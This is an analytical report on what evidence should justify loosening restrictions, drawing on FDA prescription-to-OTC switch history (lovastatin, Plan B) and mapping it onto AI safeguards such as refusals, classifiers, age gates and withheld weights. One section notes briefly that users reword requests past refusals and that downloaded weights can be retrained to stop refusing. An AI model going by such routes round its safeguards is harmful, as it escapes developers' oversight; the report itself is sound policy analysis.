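# What Evidence Should Justify Relaxing Restrictions on AI Models: Lessons from Prescription Drugs Moved to Over-the-Counter Sale

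## How medicines leave prescription control and how AI models are restricted

Many medicines that people now buy off the shelf once required a doctor's prescription. Regulators call the move from prescription-only to over-the-counter sale a switch, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve each one. Developers of artificial intelligence face a comparable decision when they loosen a limit on what a released model will do, or for whom. For example, they might let a model write erotica for adults, which it used to refuse, or stop blocking a class of questions about computer security. This report is about what evidence should be required before an existing restriction is loosened in either setting.

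Drug regulators have worked for decades on what evidence should justify relaxing a restriction, and they have written down much of their answer. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what evidence to use, subject to the law and their own published policies.

### The legal test in the United States

According to Duke-Margolis' *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript* (2026), the record of an FDA-backed meeting on wider access to medicines, prescription and nonprescription drugs barely existed as separate classes before 1951, when Congress created the two through the Durham-Humphrey Amendment. A drug needs a prescription if people cannot use it safely without a licensed practitioner's supervision. The FDA's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs; Request for Information* (2025) lists the possible reasons: the drug's toxicity or other potential for harm, the method of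 its use, or the "collateral measures" its use requires. For example, a drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous dose would fall under toxicity, an injection that takes skill under method of use, and regular blood tests during treatment under collateral measures. A drug that needs supervision for none of these reasons is nonprescription, so open sale is the legal default.

A drug that already carries the restriction, however, stays prescription-only by default. Under the federal regulation on switches, eCFR's *Prescription-exemption procedure*, the FDA's commissioner can exempt it only after finding that the prescription requirement is "not necessary for the protection of the public health", on the same grounds as before, and that the drug is "safe and effective for use in self-medication as directed in ...".

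The words about labeling mean that the FDA judges a drug together with the specific text that will take the doctor's place. A drug with an excellent record under prescription can fail to qualify for over-the-counter sale because nobody manages to write a label that ordinary people follow.

Any interested person may petition for a switch, and the FDA commissioner may also propose one, but in practice the evidence comes from the company that sells the drug. The company can request a full or partial switch. According to the FDA's *Prescription-to-Nonprescription (Rx-to-OTC) Switches*, a full switch moves the whole product to over-the-counter sale, while a partial switch moves some uses and keeps others on prescription.

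Not everyone accepts that the side requesting a switch should bear the burden of proof. Marty Makary, who led the FDA until May 2026, told CNBC that "everything should be over the counter" except drugs that are unsafe or addictive, that require laboratory monitoring, or that someone could use for nefarious purposes. The American Bazaar quoted Makary as saying that regulators "should be asking, why not?" Scientific American's *What if most medications were sold over the counter?* reported that some pharmacy experts saw safety risks in the idea. Halpern (2026), in *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner as Diamantas Exits*, writes that pharmacists were watching for a slowdown in nonprescription rulemaking after Makary resigned. Makary's exceptions overlap heavily with the 1951 law's grounds for requiring a prescription, so the dispute seems to be less about which drugs are dangerous than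 about which side should lose when the evidence is thin, and AI developers and their critics disagree about much the same question.

### The British class in between

The MHRA, the United Kingdom's medicines regulator, describes three classes of medicine in its *Reclassification Stakeholder Platform* (2017). Some medicines are prescription-only. Pharmacy medicines need no prescription, but only pharmacies may sell them, and a pharmacist must make or supervise the sale. Supermarkets can sell general sales list medicines. A company can apply to move a drug from prescription to pharmacy sale, and later from pharmacy to general sale, but the second move does not automatically follow the first. The MHRA's overriding principle for any of these moves is that the medicine's safety in use is well established.

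The pharmacy-only class lets a regulator loosen control of a medicine while keeping some safeguards. Pharmacists can work through a questionnaire with the buyer, and the company may have to train pharmacists or run a safety study after the change. But when the MHRA convened a group of patients, doctors and pharmacists to review earlier cases, the group thought complicated supply protocols had become a barrier to access. In its view, a change went better when the pharmacy version kept nearly the same conditions of use as the prescription one, as with chloramphenicol eye drops. It was less happy with tamsulosin, a drug for prostate symptoms, which came with different conditions and a complicated protocol.

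American law has no class of medicines sold under a pharmacist's supervision. However, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA to Weigh Switching More Prescription Drugs to Over Counter*, the FDA finalised a rule in December 2024 that lets a company attach an extra condition to nonprescription sale, such as a screening questionnaire. Without such a condition, buyers have only the label to guide them, which is why American regulators put so much effort into testing labels.

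### Testing whether people understand the label

Moving a medicine from prescription to over-the-counter sale alters its benefits and risks mainly by changing how people take it, because their only guide is then the Drug Facts label, the standard panel on American nonprescription packs. Companies usually begin their research with a label comprehension study.

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), a guidance document for companies, describes a test of whether people understand a drug's label and can apply it to a made-up situation. Participants keep the label in front of them, so the test does not measure memory. An interviewer might say that Sally is pregnant and wants to take the drug, then ask whether that is okay. Because a guess would be right half the time, the interviewer also asks why. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as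 a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know the answer will pick it because it sounds responsible.

The sample should look like the general public, including people with no interest in the drug, and the company should exclude almost nobody. People with low literacy should be included in proportion to their share of American adults. The FDA wants researchers to measure reading skill with a validated test, because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute. It also wants participants with a range of reading levels from American fourth to eighth grade (roughly ages nine to fourteen). This is sensible, because an average taken mostly from good readers could hide the label's failure among the people most likely to misuse the drug.

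The company must fix the pass mark before the study begins. It names the messages that matter most, normally those with the gravest consequences if someone misses them, and sets a target for each. It is not enough for the observed score to reach the target. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, has to lie above it. For a large sample that lower end is about

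p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of participants. Take an invented target of 85 percent. If 88 percent of 400 people answer correctly, the lower end is 84.8 percent and the study fails. With the same 88 percent among 1,000 people it is 86.0 percent, and the study succeeds. A company with a weak or small study therefore cannot benefit from its own uncertainty. Where a study has several key messages, it typically has to succeed on all of them.

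The FDA's guidance gives no number for the target and ties the level to the clinical significance of the message. Duke-Margolis illustrates this with a fictional inhaled drug for high blood pressure. One rare prescription medicine would make the drug dangerous, so nearly everyone who takes that medicine must heed the warning. Taking the dose in the evening reduces its effect by about 5 percent, so the instruction about timing needs a low pass mark or none. The numbers are still open to argument. *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs* (2026), Duke-Margolis' discussion guide for the same meeting, asks participants what thresholds might be appropriate and how to determine them.

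A person can explain a warning correctly and still ignore it. The FDA writes in the 2010 guidance that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior", and it tells companies not to ask participants what they intend to do.

### Testing whether the right people choose the drug

A self-selection study tests whether people can correctly judge if a drug is suitable for them, given their own health. In the FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), the first question is "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" Researchers compare each answer with the participant's medical facts. Participants are people who might want the drug or, where a particular condition makes it dangerous, people who have that condition. The company has to seek out people with the condition because a general sample might include very few of them. People with low literacy also take part.

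The result of such a study can depend heavily on how it is scored. Suppose 1,000 people take part and the drug suits 900 of them. Of those 900, 700 choose it and 200 decline. Of the 100 people who should not take it, 40 choose it and 60 decline. Then 76 percent of all participants decided correctly, and about 95 percent of those who chose the drug were right to, but only 60 percent of the people it could hurt declined it. All three measures are legitimate under the FDA's guidance, and a company free to choose afterwards would presumably report the 95 percent figure. The agency therefore wants the protocol to specify, before the study starts, a measure that fits the issue of greatest concern, along with a target that has a clinical rationale and the same confidence-interval rule as before.

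The company should also define in advance which exceptions it will accept. For example, a 54-year-old who picks a drug for people aged 55 and over has technically chosen wrongly. Under a predefined exception, the company may count the choice as correct if that person knows the age limit and turns 55 next month. The study report needs to explain any exceptions added later.

Even a well-run self-selection study measures only a person's decision about whether to use a drug. The FDA cautions that this decision does not necessarily predict whether the person will use the drug, or use it properly.

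### Testing what people do at home

For that, companies run actual use studies, which neither guidance document covers in detail. Participants read the package in a shop-like setting, decide whether to buy the drug, then take it home and use it unsupervised. Researchers use diaries or later interviews to record what doses participants took, how long they continued, and whether they followed the label's instructions on when to stop.

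Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, review studies of omeprazole, a heartburn drug. In a comprehension study, 95 percent of participants understood that the dose was one tablet, and 91 percent understood that the course lasted 14 days. In an actual use study, 19 percent did not meet at least one of the label's six conditions for choosing the drug, and 21 percent did not follow the regimen. Part of the gap arises because meeting all six conditions is harder than understanding any one of them. Still, the results suggest that high comprehension scores are limited evidence that people will use a drug correctly.

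Actual use studies probably also overstate how well people follow the label. Participants know that researchers are watching, and filling in a daily diary reminds them to follow the directions. Catlin and Brass treat the results of all three kinds of study as idealised, and consider it uncertain how well they predict behaviour after approval. They cite one study of products already on open sale in which 54 percent of buyers of another type of heartburn drug did not fit the criteria on the label. In another, only about 24 percent of people using products with acetaminophen (paracetamol) knew both that the product contained it and that they should not combine two such products. However, they describe the overall safety record of American nonprescription drugs as outstanding. Most departures from a label do no harm, so an error rate is of little use without knowing what the errors lead to.

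Studies can also be too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a study of 1,000 people would have about a 90 percent chance of including no case.

### The years of prescription use behind a switch

Rare harms have to be found some other way, and most are found before the switch. The drug has already passed clinical trials, and doctors have usually prescribed it for years. The FDA requires the applicant to submit safety surveillance data from that period as well as the consumer evidence. The three consumer studies therefore have a fairly narrow purpose, which is to measure the extra benefit and risk of removing the doctor. One presentation at the Duke-Margolis meeting scored each likely mistake by its frequency and severity, giving severity more weight. It also said that convenience alone could not justify an added clinical risk.

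Consumer studies are the smaller part of the evidence, so an AI developer who copied only those would miss most of it. The FDA's general rule is that the less is known about a drug's use without a practitioner, the more data it will typically require. Some drugs go straight to over-the-counter sale with no prescription period, and their makers may have to run new clinical trials.

A drug's clean record under prescription is partly a result of the restriction that the company now wants to remove, because doctors kept the drug away from patients it would have hurt and noticed when something went wrong. Likewise, when an AI developer points to a low rate of incidents while a block was in force, the block may be partly responsible for that rate.

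### How developers restrict AI models

Developers combine several kinds of restriction on AI models, with no single equivalent of prescription status. These restrictions differ in where they apply and how easily the developer can restore them.

One kind of restriction, the trained refusal, is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers create it during training by giving the model examples of requests to refuse and rewarding it for refusing them. Because there is no readable list of forbidden requests, the restriction is imprecise. The model may refuse a harmless question that resembles a harmful one, and it may answer a harmful question that a user has reworded. To loosen a refusal, the developer retrains the model or changes its standing instructions, and either step can cause unintended changes in the model's other behaviour.

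A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that reads requests, outputs or both, and blocks or reroutes whatever scores above a threshold. Developers may deliberately set the threshold low so that the classifier also stops a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. Loosening the restriction can then be as simple as raising the threshold, which the developer can lower again within hours.

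A classifier can make the same two kinds of error as people in a self-selection study. Letting a harmful request through (a false negative) is like a person taking a drug they should avoid, and blocking a harmless request (a false positive) is like a person declining a drug that could have benefited them. The choice of measure matters just as much for classifiers. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer could truthfully say that this system is 99 percent accurate or that about 99 percent of its blocks are mistakes.

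Age gates restrict access by user instead of by request. The service may ask for a birth date, inspect an identity document, or estimate age from a face or writing style. Medicine labels have age limits too, but buyers apply those limits themselves and usually have no reason to cheat, while a fifteen-year-old facing an age gate often does.

With vetted access, the developer checks who people or organisations are and what they want the model for, then gives those it approves a version with fewer restrictions than the public gets. This seems to be the nearest equivalent to a prescription, though a loose one, because a doctor considers each patient and each course of treatment, whereas a vetted user may send thousands of requests that no one considers individually. Vetted access is perhaps closer to the licence that lets a doctor prescribe.

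Finally, a developer can withhold the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and run the model only on computers it controls. Every other restriction depends to some degree on this one, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a classifier or age gate and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A regulator can return a drug to prescription and have it taken off open shelves, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

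### Possible counterparts

Two differences make it harder to apply the methods of the drug studies to AI models. First, buyers of a medicine read the label and decide whether it is suitable for them, while an AI developer's system does most of the screening, so studies often need to test the system rather than the user's understanding. Second, drug studies look for honest mistakes by people who want to get better. Someone who wants to misuse a model would easily pass a comprehension test, so any AI version of these studies needs participants who are trying to get past the control.

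The pairings below are therefore a hypothesis. The histories of particular drugs and particular AI models will show how far it holds.

| Evidence for a drug switch | Possible AI counterpart | What the counterpart would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension study | Written test requests with agreed right answers, to check that the model or classifier applies the new rule | What real users will ask, and how they will reword it |
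| Self-selection study | A trial of the age check or vetting process that deliberately includes people it should turn away | What people do once they are in |
| Actual use study | A limited release with monitoring, and with measures and pass marks set beforehand | Rare harms, and harm that happens out of the developer's sight |
| Safety record from prescription use | Records from vetted users and earlier models, plus tests of uplift (how much the model adds to other available tools) | How people behave who never had access under the restriction |

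## Statins: whether the right people choose the medicine

Lovastatin is the clearest case of a drug failing on self-selection. It is a statin, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, which can build up in artery walls and lead to heart attacks. Merck sold lovastatin by prescription as Mevacor and asked the FDA in 2000, 2005 and 2007 for permission to sell a low dose over the counter. Each time, the FDA consulted two advisory committees of outside experts, whose recommendations it usually follows but is not bound by. The committees recommended against approval all three times, although nearly everyone at the last two meetings agreed that the drug itself was safe.

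High cholesterol has no symptoms, which makes a statin much harder to sell over the counter than a headache pill. People can feel a headache and soon tell whether the pill worked. Someone considering a statin needs a blood test to learn their cholesterol level, then has to combine the result with age, sex and other risk factors to judge whether the drug would help. They need another blood test to find out whether it is working. Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, put this objection first in his *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)* when the panels met in 2005. He opposed all three applications, but his testimony rests largely on quotations from the FDA's own reviews of Merck's studies.

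In 2000 Merck proposed selling a 10-milligram dose of Mevacor over the counter, but the FDA and its advisers rejected it because they doubted its safety and efficacy. The agency was also unhappy with the consumer research. According to The Pink Sheet's *OTC Statin Physician Follow-Up Label Comprehension Not Shown*, the FDA's Karen Lechter advised Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb, which also wanted to sell a statin over the counter, to design comprehension studies that did not assume consumers would understand how to use the drugs. Merck had offered to supplement the label with customer education and a free telephone service for screening and advice, according to The Tan Sheet's *Toll-Free Screening, Advice Service Would Enchance OTC Mevacor*.

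### What shoppers did in the 2005 study

Merck returned with a 20-milligram dose, at about a dollar a pill, and narrower criteria for who should take it. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* lists them as men aged 45 or over and women aged 55 or over, with LDL cholesterol of 130 to 170 milligrams per decilitre and two risk factors for coronary heart disease. People with lower LDL have less to gain from a statin, while people with higher LDL may need a stronger dose than 20 milligrams. The label also told users to have another cholesterol test after six weeks, and to stop taking the drug and see a doctor if their LDL was above 129, according to The Pink Sheet's *OTC Mevacor Label Illustrates New Approach Toward Approval* (2004).

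Merck ran an actual use study, the Consumer Use Study of OTC Mevacor (CUSTOM), to find out what people would do with such a label. In 14 shopping malls, 3,316 people looked at the package in a simulated shop and decided whether to buy the drug. Those who bought it then decided whether to keep taking it. The study had no comparison group.

The study found no new serious safety problems, but the wrong people often took the drug. According to figures the FDA's Daiva Shetty presented to the panels, a third of users did not know their LDL level at the first visit. Nearly 43 percent had fewer than two risk factors, and 55 percent had at least one of the label's "relative contraindications", meaning reasons for caution. About 63 percent of users had the follow-up cholesterol test, and 36 percent of those had reached the target, so fewer than a quarter of all users had a test result showing that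 they had reached it.

Pregnancy was a particular worry. About 41 percent of users were women, and nearly 38 percent of those women were below the age limit of 55, or roughly one user in six overall. Lovastatin carried the FDA's strictest pregnancy warning. The evidence of harm to a fetus was limited, but a woman gains nothing from treating high cholesterol for the few months of a pregnancy, so even a small risk was not worth taking. Most of the panel thought the warning on the proposed label was inadequate.

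The FDA reviewer whom Wolfe quotes found the self-selection results the most disturbing part of the study. More than 80 percent of subjects did not select appropriately. Only 484 users chose correctly at the start, and 86 percent of those had a doctor's input, leaving 68 who chose correctly without it.

The other 416 correct choices are weak evidence for over-the-counter sale. Merck needed to show that people could use the label in place of a doctor, but most of these choices involved a doctor, so they mainly show that doctors can apply the label. Some of the 416 people would presumably have chosen correctly without a doctor, but the study doesn't show how many. Most panel members also did not expect shoppers to consult doctors nearly as often once the drug was on open shelves.

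Merck's side saw the same consultations as a success. Eric Brass, who later wrote the review of nonprescription labels with Catlin, reported that nearly half of the high-risk people in CUSTOM took the drug only after a doctor approved it, according to The Tan Sheet's *Mevacor OTC Actual-Use Study Data May Answer Future NDAC Questions*. This argument has some merit, because a shopper who is unsure and asks a doctor has behaved well. If the FDA scored choices strictly against the label, it would have counted a high-risk person's choice as an error even when a doctor had agreed to the low dose. But the argument depends on doctors staying involved, and Merck was asking to sell the drug without requiring a doctor's involvement.

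Merck's label comprehension study had even worse results. Of the respondents who said they could start taking the drug right away, only 1 percent were correct. When few people in a sample are suitable for a drug, even a modest error rate among the rest will produce more wrong yeses than right ones. Still, with 99 wrong yeses for every right one, the label did not do much to deter unsuitable people.

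The panels voted 20 to 3 against approval in January 2005. They agreed unanimously that Merck's intended users deserved treatment and that 20 milligrams was safe without liver tests. All but one member accepted the risk of muscle damage. Frank Davidoff, who voted no, thought selling statins this way was the right thing to do but said "I don't think we are there yet", according to PharmaTimes' *FDA panel rejects OTC Mevacor*. The FDA then refused approval, as it had after the first application.

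### The 2007 study and its two opposite errors

Merck rewrote the label and ran a self-selection study called SELECT, with more than 1,400 participants at 14 sites. MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* describes a simulated shop with a pharmacist available to answer questions. Participants saw one of two labels. One gave the eligibility limits as LDL and the other as total cholesterol, and both included a decision tree. The target group was much the same as before: men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older, with LDL of 130 to 170 and one additional risk factor. Merck put a refrigerator magnet in the package to remind people to call their doctor about muscle pain.

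About 72 percent of participants correctly judged whether lovastatin was appropriate for them. Of the 662 people who saw the LDL label, 473 (71.5 percent) were correct, but only 34 of them rightly said that the drug was for them. The other 439 rightly said that it was not. A label that led everyone to say no would make those 34 answers wrong, but it would correct the answer of every unsuitable person who had said yes. It would therefore score higher than Merck's label if more than 34 unsuitable people had said yes.

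Many people in the LDL group probably decided to buy the drug when they should not have. Wolfe, in *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*, cites the FDA medical officer's finding that 75 percent of the people who decided to buy it in the SELECT study were not appropriate candidates. The share ranged from 65 to 93 percent, depending on sex and on the part of the study, and the medical officer called the results "sobering". If three-quarters of the decisions to buy in the LDL group were also wrong, about 100 people in that group wrongly decided to buy, and a label that turned everyone away would have scored about 82 percent for correct decisions.

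Some buyers were unsuitable because their risk of heart disease was too low. Of those who decided to buy lovastatin, 21.5 percent had less than a 5 percent chance of developing coronary heart disease within ten years. There was no evidence that the drug helped people at such low risk, and taking it would have exposed them to a small risk of liver or muscle damage.

Others needed more treatment than Merck's product offered. It was meant to prevent a first heart attack in people at moderate risk, yet about 30 percent of participants who already had heart disease or diabetes, or had had a stroke, wanted to buy it. Half of the people in this group who were already taking a cholesterol drug said they would switch to Mevacor, which was a weaker statin for most of them. Almost a third of the would-be buyers on another cholesterol drug planned to take both, a combination that can raise the risk of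 serious muscle damage.

Merck could not fix these mistakes just by making the label sound more or less cautious, because some buyers were at too little risk for the drug and others at too much. A sentence about the dangers of high cholesterol might persuade an untreated person at moderate risk to buy, but it would also appeal to someone recovering from a heart attack who ought to be on a higher dose. The label had to deter everyone outside a fairly narrow range of risk, and many of those people did not know whether their risk was too low or too high.

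In December 2007 the panels voted 11 to 2 that the SELECT study had not shown that consumers could judge correctly whether the drug was right for them. They voted 10 to 2 against approval, with one abstention. Panel members also objected that Merck had no new study of how people would use the drug in real life. They had few complaints about the medicine itself. The FDA's preliminary review had called it "reasonably safe and effective" for people at moderate risk who used it properly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication*. The agency again did not approve the switch.

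### What the refusals may have cost

Merck's case was mainly about people who were getting no treatment. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Panel Keep Mevacor off shelves* (2007), the company's head of regulatory affairs for nonprescription drugs said that fewer than a third of the 20 million Americans with moderately high cholesterol were being treated, which would leave more than 13 million untreated. Alastair Wood, who chaired the 2005 meeting and voted for approval, agreed that most people at risk were not getting the treatment they should have. Merck also responded to the worry about high-risk buyers. KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status* summarised its argument that some of these buyers were not under a doctor's care, so nonprescription Mevacor would give them some protection rather than none.

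Davidoff cited an estimate from a large trial that about 35 people must take a statin for six years to prevent one cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack. If a million suitable people who would otherwise go untreated took lovastatin for six years with the same benefit, they would have roughly 29,000 fewer events, some of which would have been fatal. Refusing to allow over-the-counter sale can therefore lead to deaths too, though nobody records a heart attack as the result of a drug staying on prescription.

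Davidoff drew the opposite conclusion from the same trial, arguing that the benefit "melts away under conditions of OTC use". If only a quarter of buyers are suitable, as in SELECT, and the rest gain nothing, it takes 140 buyers to prevent one event, and more if people give up early. Wolfe also pointed out that half the patients in the trial Merck relied on had moved up to 40 milligrams. Merck itself said this made it impossible to estimate the benefit of 20 milligrams directly.

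The assumption that unsuitable buyers gain nothing is too harsh, because a person with heart disease who takes no statin would probably benefit more from a weak one than someone at moderate risk would. But a person with heart disease who gives up a stronger statin for the weak one would be worse off. So whether wider sale would have helped high-risk people on balance depends on what they would have taken otherwise, and Merck's studies could not establish that. CUSTOM had no comparison group, and SELECT recorded only what people in a mock shop said they would do.

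Michael McClung, who voted no in 2005, was unsure whether nonprescription sale was "actually better than a physician-based approach". This seems like the right comparison, and it does not obviously favour refusal if doctors leave most people at risk untreated. The panels had good reason to say that Merck had not shown that self-selection worked. But a high rate of wrong choices does not by itself show net harm, and the evidence never established whether keeping lovastatin on prescription prevented more harm than it caused.

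### Letting a questionnaire decide

Several panel members who voted no in 2005 said they would have supported sale through pharmacists, but US law has no pharmacy-only class of medicines. Britain had put another Merck statin, simvastatin, on pharmacy-only sale in 2004, and pharmacists there had to go through a questionnaire with each buyer. But in a survey that Wolfe cites, pharmacists said that supplying a statin required a full assessment of the customer's cardiovascular risk and access to full clinical information.

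American companies and the FDA eventually turned to computerized questionnaires. The FDA's *Innovative Approaches for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2018), a draft guidance, suggested that buyers might have to take a self-selection test in a mobile app, and could buy the drug only if their answers showed that it was suitable. Buyers then only have to enter the right facts, instead of remembering the criteria, weighing them against each other and deciding for themselves.

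AstraZeneca tried this with a low dose of rosuvastatin, a statin it sells as Crestor. In an early study of 500 people, clinicians also assessed the participants, without seeing the web application's data. HBW Insight's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem* reports that the application's results matched the clinicians' in 481 cases. Of these, 458 were people who should not take the drug and only 23 were people who should, so most of the matches, as in SELECT, were correct refusals. Still, even if the application had wrongly approved all 19 people on whom it and the clinicians differed, 23 of the 42 people it approved would have been suitable, or 55 percent, compared with about 25 percent of the would-be buyers in SELECT.

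The larger trial, TACTiC (the Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers), was a six-month actual use study of 1,196 people. Participants entered their cholesterol values, blood pressure, other medicines and personal details into the application. It calculated their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a standard formula, then displayed "do not use", "ask a doctor" or "OK to use". Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024) reports that the initial outcome matched the clinician's assessment for 90.7 percent of participants (95 percent confidence interval 88.9 to 92.3), and that the final decision about using the drug matched for 98.1 percent. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5 percent. Twenty-seven people had serious adverse events, none of which were caused by the drug.

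The difference between the 90.7 percent and SELECT's 72 percent does not isolate the effect of the software. MedPath's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, says that the trial would enrol people who already qualified for treatment based on the data they entered. This design can show how often the application approves people a clinician would reject, but it shows much less about suitable people the application rejected. A sample made up mostly of good candidates will also produce fewer wrong approvals than the general public would. The 500-person study partly fills this gap because most of its participants were unsuitable, but it involved no treatment.

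The participants were also easier to serve than the general public. They had to read English and have internet access, and only 4.1 percent had limited literacy, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024). The trial had no comparison group either, so it does not show whether such a product would reach the untreated people Merck had talked about.

Neither study provides much evidence about dishonest answers. People can ignore a printed label that tells them not to take the drug, and people rejected by a questionnaire can go back and enter a lower blood pressure. This may not matter much for statins, because most people have little reason to lie to get a cholesterol drug. It would matter more for a product that unsuitable people badly want.

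### The 2024 rule and its results so far

In December 2024 the FDA turned the idea into a rule. A company may propose an extra step when the label alone cannot give consumers all the information they need to choose or use the drug correctly, according to the FDA's page *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024). Consumers must complete the step successfully before they can buy or use the drug. The rule took effect on 27 May 2025, after the Trump administration froze new regulations.

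In practice, a company has to show that an ordinary label fails before it can add an extra condition such as the questionnaire. Its application must state why the condition is necessary and how it ensures correct selection, correct use or both, and must include adequate supporting data, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports the steps recommended by Theresa Michele, who directs the FDA's nonprescription drugs office. The company writes a complete label, improves it, tests it on consumers, and proposes an extra condition only if the tests show that the label is not enough. Michele complained of applicants "cherry-picking the warnings and precautions you like and ignoring the rest". Requiring companies to test the label first seems a reasonable way to stop them from using software to avoid writing a clear one, although it also means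 paying for studies that everyone expects to go badly. Merck has arguably already shown that an ordinary label fails for statins.

Michele also said that the ideal drug for this route would need no laboratory tests or monitoring, have simple dosing and cause very few serious side effects. She acknowledged that few drugs meet every criterion. A statin does not, because the questionnaire is useless to someone who has not had a cholesterol test. The software combines the facts for people, but they still have to obtain them.

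As of July 2026, the FDA had approved no drug under the rule. A consultant quoted by Hayes in October 2025 expected AstraZeneca to be the first to apply, with Crestor. Another candidate is the erectile dysfunction drug Cialis. Citeline's *First Green Light In US For ED Drug OTC Switch* reported that the FDA had lifted its hold on an actual use trial of Cialis planned by Opella, then Sanofi's consumer business. FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) suggested that the lack of new products under the rule may have been one reason the FDA called its public meeting on access to nonprescription drugs.

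It is early to call the rule a failure, since these studies take years, but companies may also have too little financial incentive to apply. Merck's branded Mevacor had less than 0.25 percent of the lovastatin market by 2006, and approval would have given it three years as the only over-the-counter seller. The new rule allows the prescription and nonprescription versions of a drug to be sold at the same time. The trade association for nonprescription drug makers, CHPA (2024), said it was "extremely concerned" that this would weaken the incentive to apply, presumably because the new version would have to compete with cheap prescription generics that insurance often covers. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on Rx-to-non-Rx switches using the 505(b)(2) pathway* reports that the FDA has since asked for comments on how companies other than the original manufacturer might move a drug to over-the-counter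 sale.

Merck had persuaded its critics that lovastatin was safe for the people described on the label, but its bid for over-the-counter sale failed because it could not show that those were the people who would take it. Years of prescription data did not help, since doctors had chosen who took the drug. AI developers who relax a restriction for one group, such as adults identified by age prediction, likewise have to show that the capability is safe for that group and that the screening lets in few people outside it.

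## Contraceptive pills and naloxone: approval on incomplete evidence

Lovastatin stayed on prescription because Merck could not show that the right people would take it. The FDA has approved other switches on evidence with gaps that look just as serious. In 2023 it approved Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, although 30 percent of the users in the main trial had reported taking more tablets than they received. That year it also approved naloxone nasal spray, an antidote to opioid overdose, without an actual use study. Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, took much longer. The FDA's advisers and its reviewing offices supported open sale by early 2004, but it did not go on open sale to girls and women of every age until 2013.

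These outcomes make more sense if one compares the harm a wrong approval would do with the harm a delay would do. The history of Plan B shows how much the result depends on who makes the comparison.

### Plan B: what the studies showed

Plan B contains levonorgestrel, a hormone that ordinary contraceptive pills contain in smaller doses. Originally, a woman took one pill within 72 hours of unprotected sex and a second 12 hours later, which cut her risk of pregnancy by about 89 percent. The pills work better the sooner she takes them, so waiting to see a doctor can make them less effective. The FDA approved Plan B for prescription use in 1999, and in April 2003 its maker, Women's Capital Corporation, applied to sell it over the counter. The fullest account of what followed is *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits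 federal agencies for Congress.

The company submitted a label comprehension study and an actual use study of 585 people. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted, 27 to 1 on each question, that consumers could use Plan B as the label directed and that the results applied to the general population, including adolescents. They voted 23 to 4 to recommend the switch to over-the-counter sale.

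The evidence on younger teenagers was limited, however, because only 29 participants were aged 14 to 16 and none were younger. Among participants aged 16 or under, 82 percent took the second pill on time, compared with 78 percent of those aged 17 and over. But with only about 30 people in the younger group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 65 to 95 percent. Even an FDA reviewer who favoured approval thought there were too few young participants to judge whether easy access would lead to riskier sex.

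FDA staff looked for other evidence to fill the gap. They found five studies in which researchers had given women emergency contraception in advance, which resembles selling it over the counter. In the largest, with 2,090 women aged 15 to 24, unprotected sex became less common and sexually transmitted infections did not increase. A study of 301 women aged 15 to 20 and a smaller one of adolescent mothers had similar results. Staff also pointed out that the FDA routinely applied findings from older patients to adolescents, that the original safety data covered more than 15,000 women, and that pregnancy is more dangerous for young teenagers than for adults.

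### Plan B: what officials decided

In May 2004 Steven Galson, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, refused the application. He argued that young adolescents are more impulsive than older ones, that open sale might encourage them to have unsafe sex, and that data on older teenagers could not show whether it would. He discounted the advance-supply studies because they either did not cover the general population or gave participants more education than they would get in a shop. This criticism was fair, and the director of the FDA's paediatric therapeutics office shared his concern about extrapolating from older teenagers.

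How he reached the decision is harder to defend. Galson acknowledged to GAO that no one had ever refused a switch because of adolescents' cognitive development, though the FDA disputed that his reasoning was novel. He said he had been "90 percent sure" of the refusal in January, about three months before the staff finished their reviews. Four days before the refusal letter went out, he asked a colleague for help with wording about cognitive development. Senior officials gave conflicting accounts of when the decision was made. The directors who would normally have signed the letter disagreed with his reasoning, and none of them signed. Of the 23 switch applications that FDA advisory committees considered between 1994 and 2004, Plan B was the only one the agency turned down after the committees recommended approval.

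The refusal also went further than Galson's worry justified, because the data were thin for girls under 16 but his letter kept the product on prescription for adults as well. The letter suggested selling Plan B over the counter to women aged 16 and over and by prescription to younger ones. Barr Pharmaceuticals, which had bought the product, proposed that in July 2004. The FDA did not approve over-the-counter sale until August 2006, and only for women aged 18 and over, with pharmacists keeping the packs behind the counter. In 2009, after a federal court ruling, the agency lowered the limit to 17, and girls below that age still needed a prescription, as *Contraception and abortion information and care in community pharmacy for adolescents* notes.

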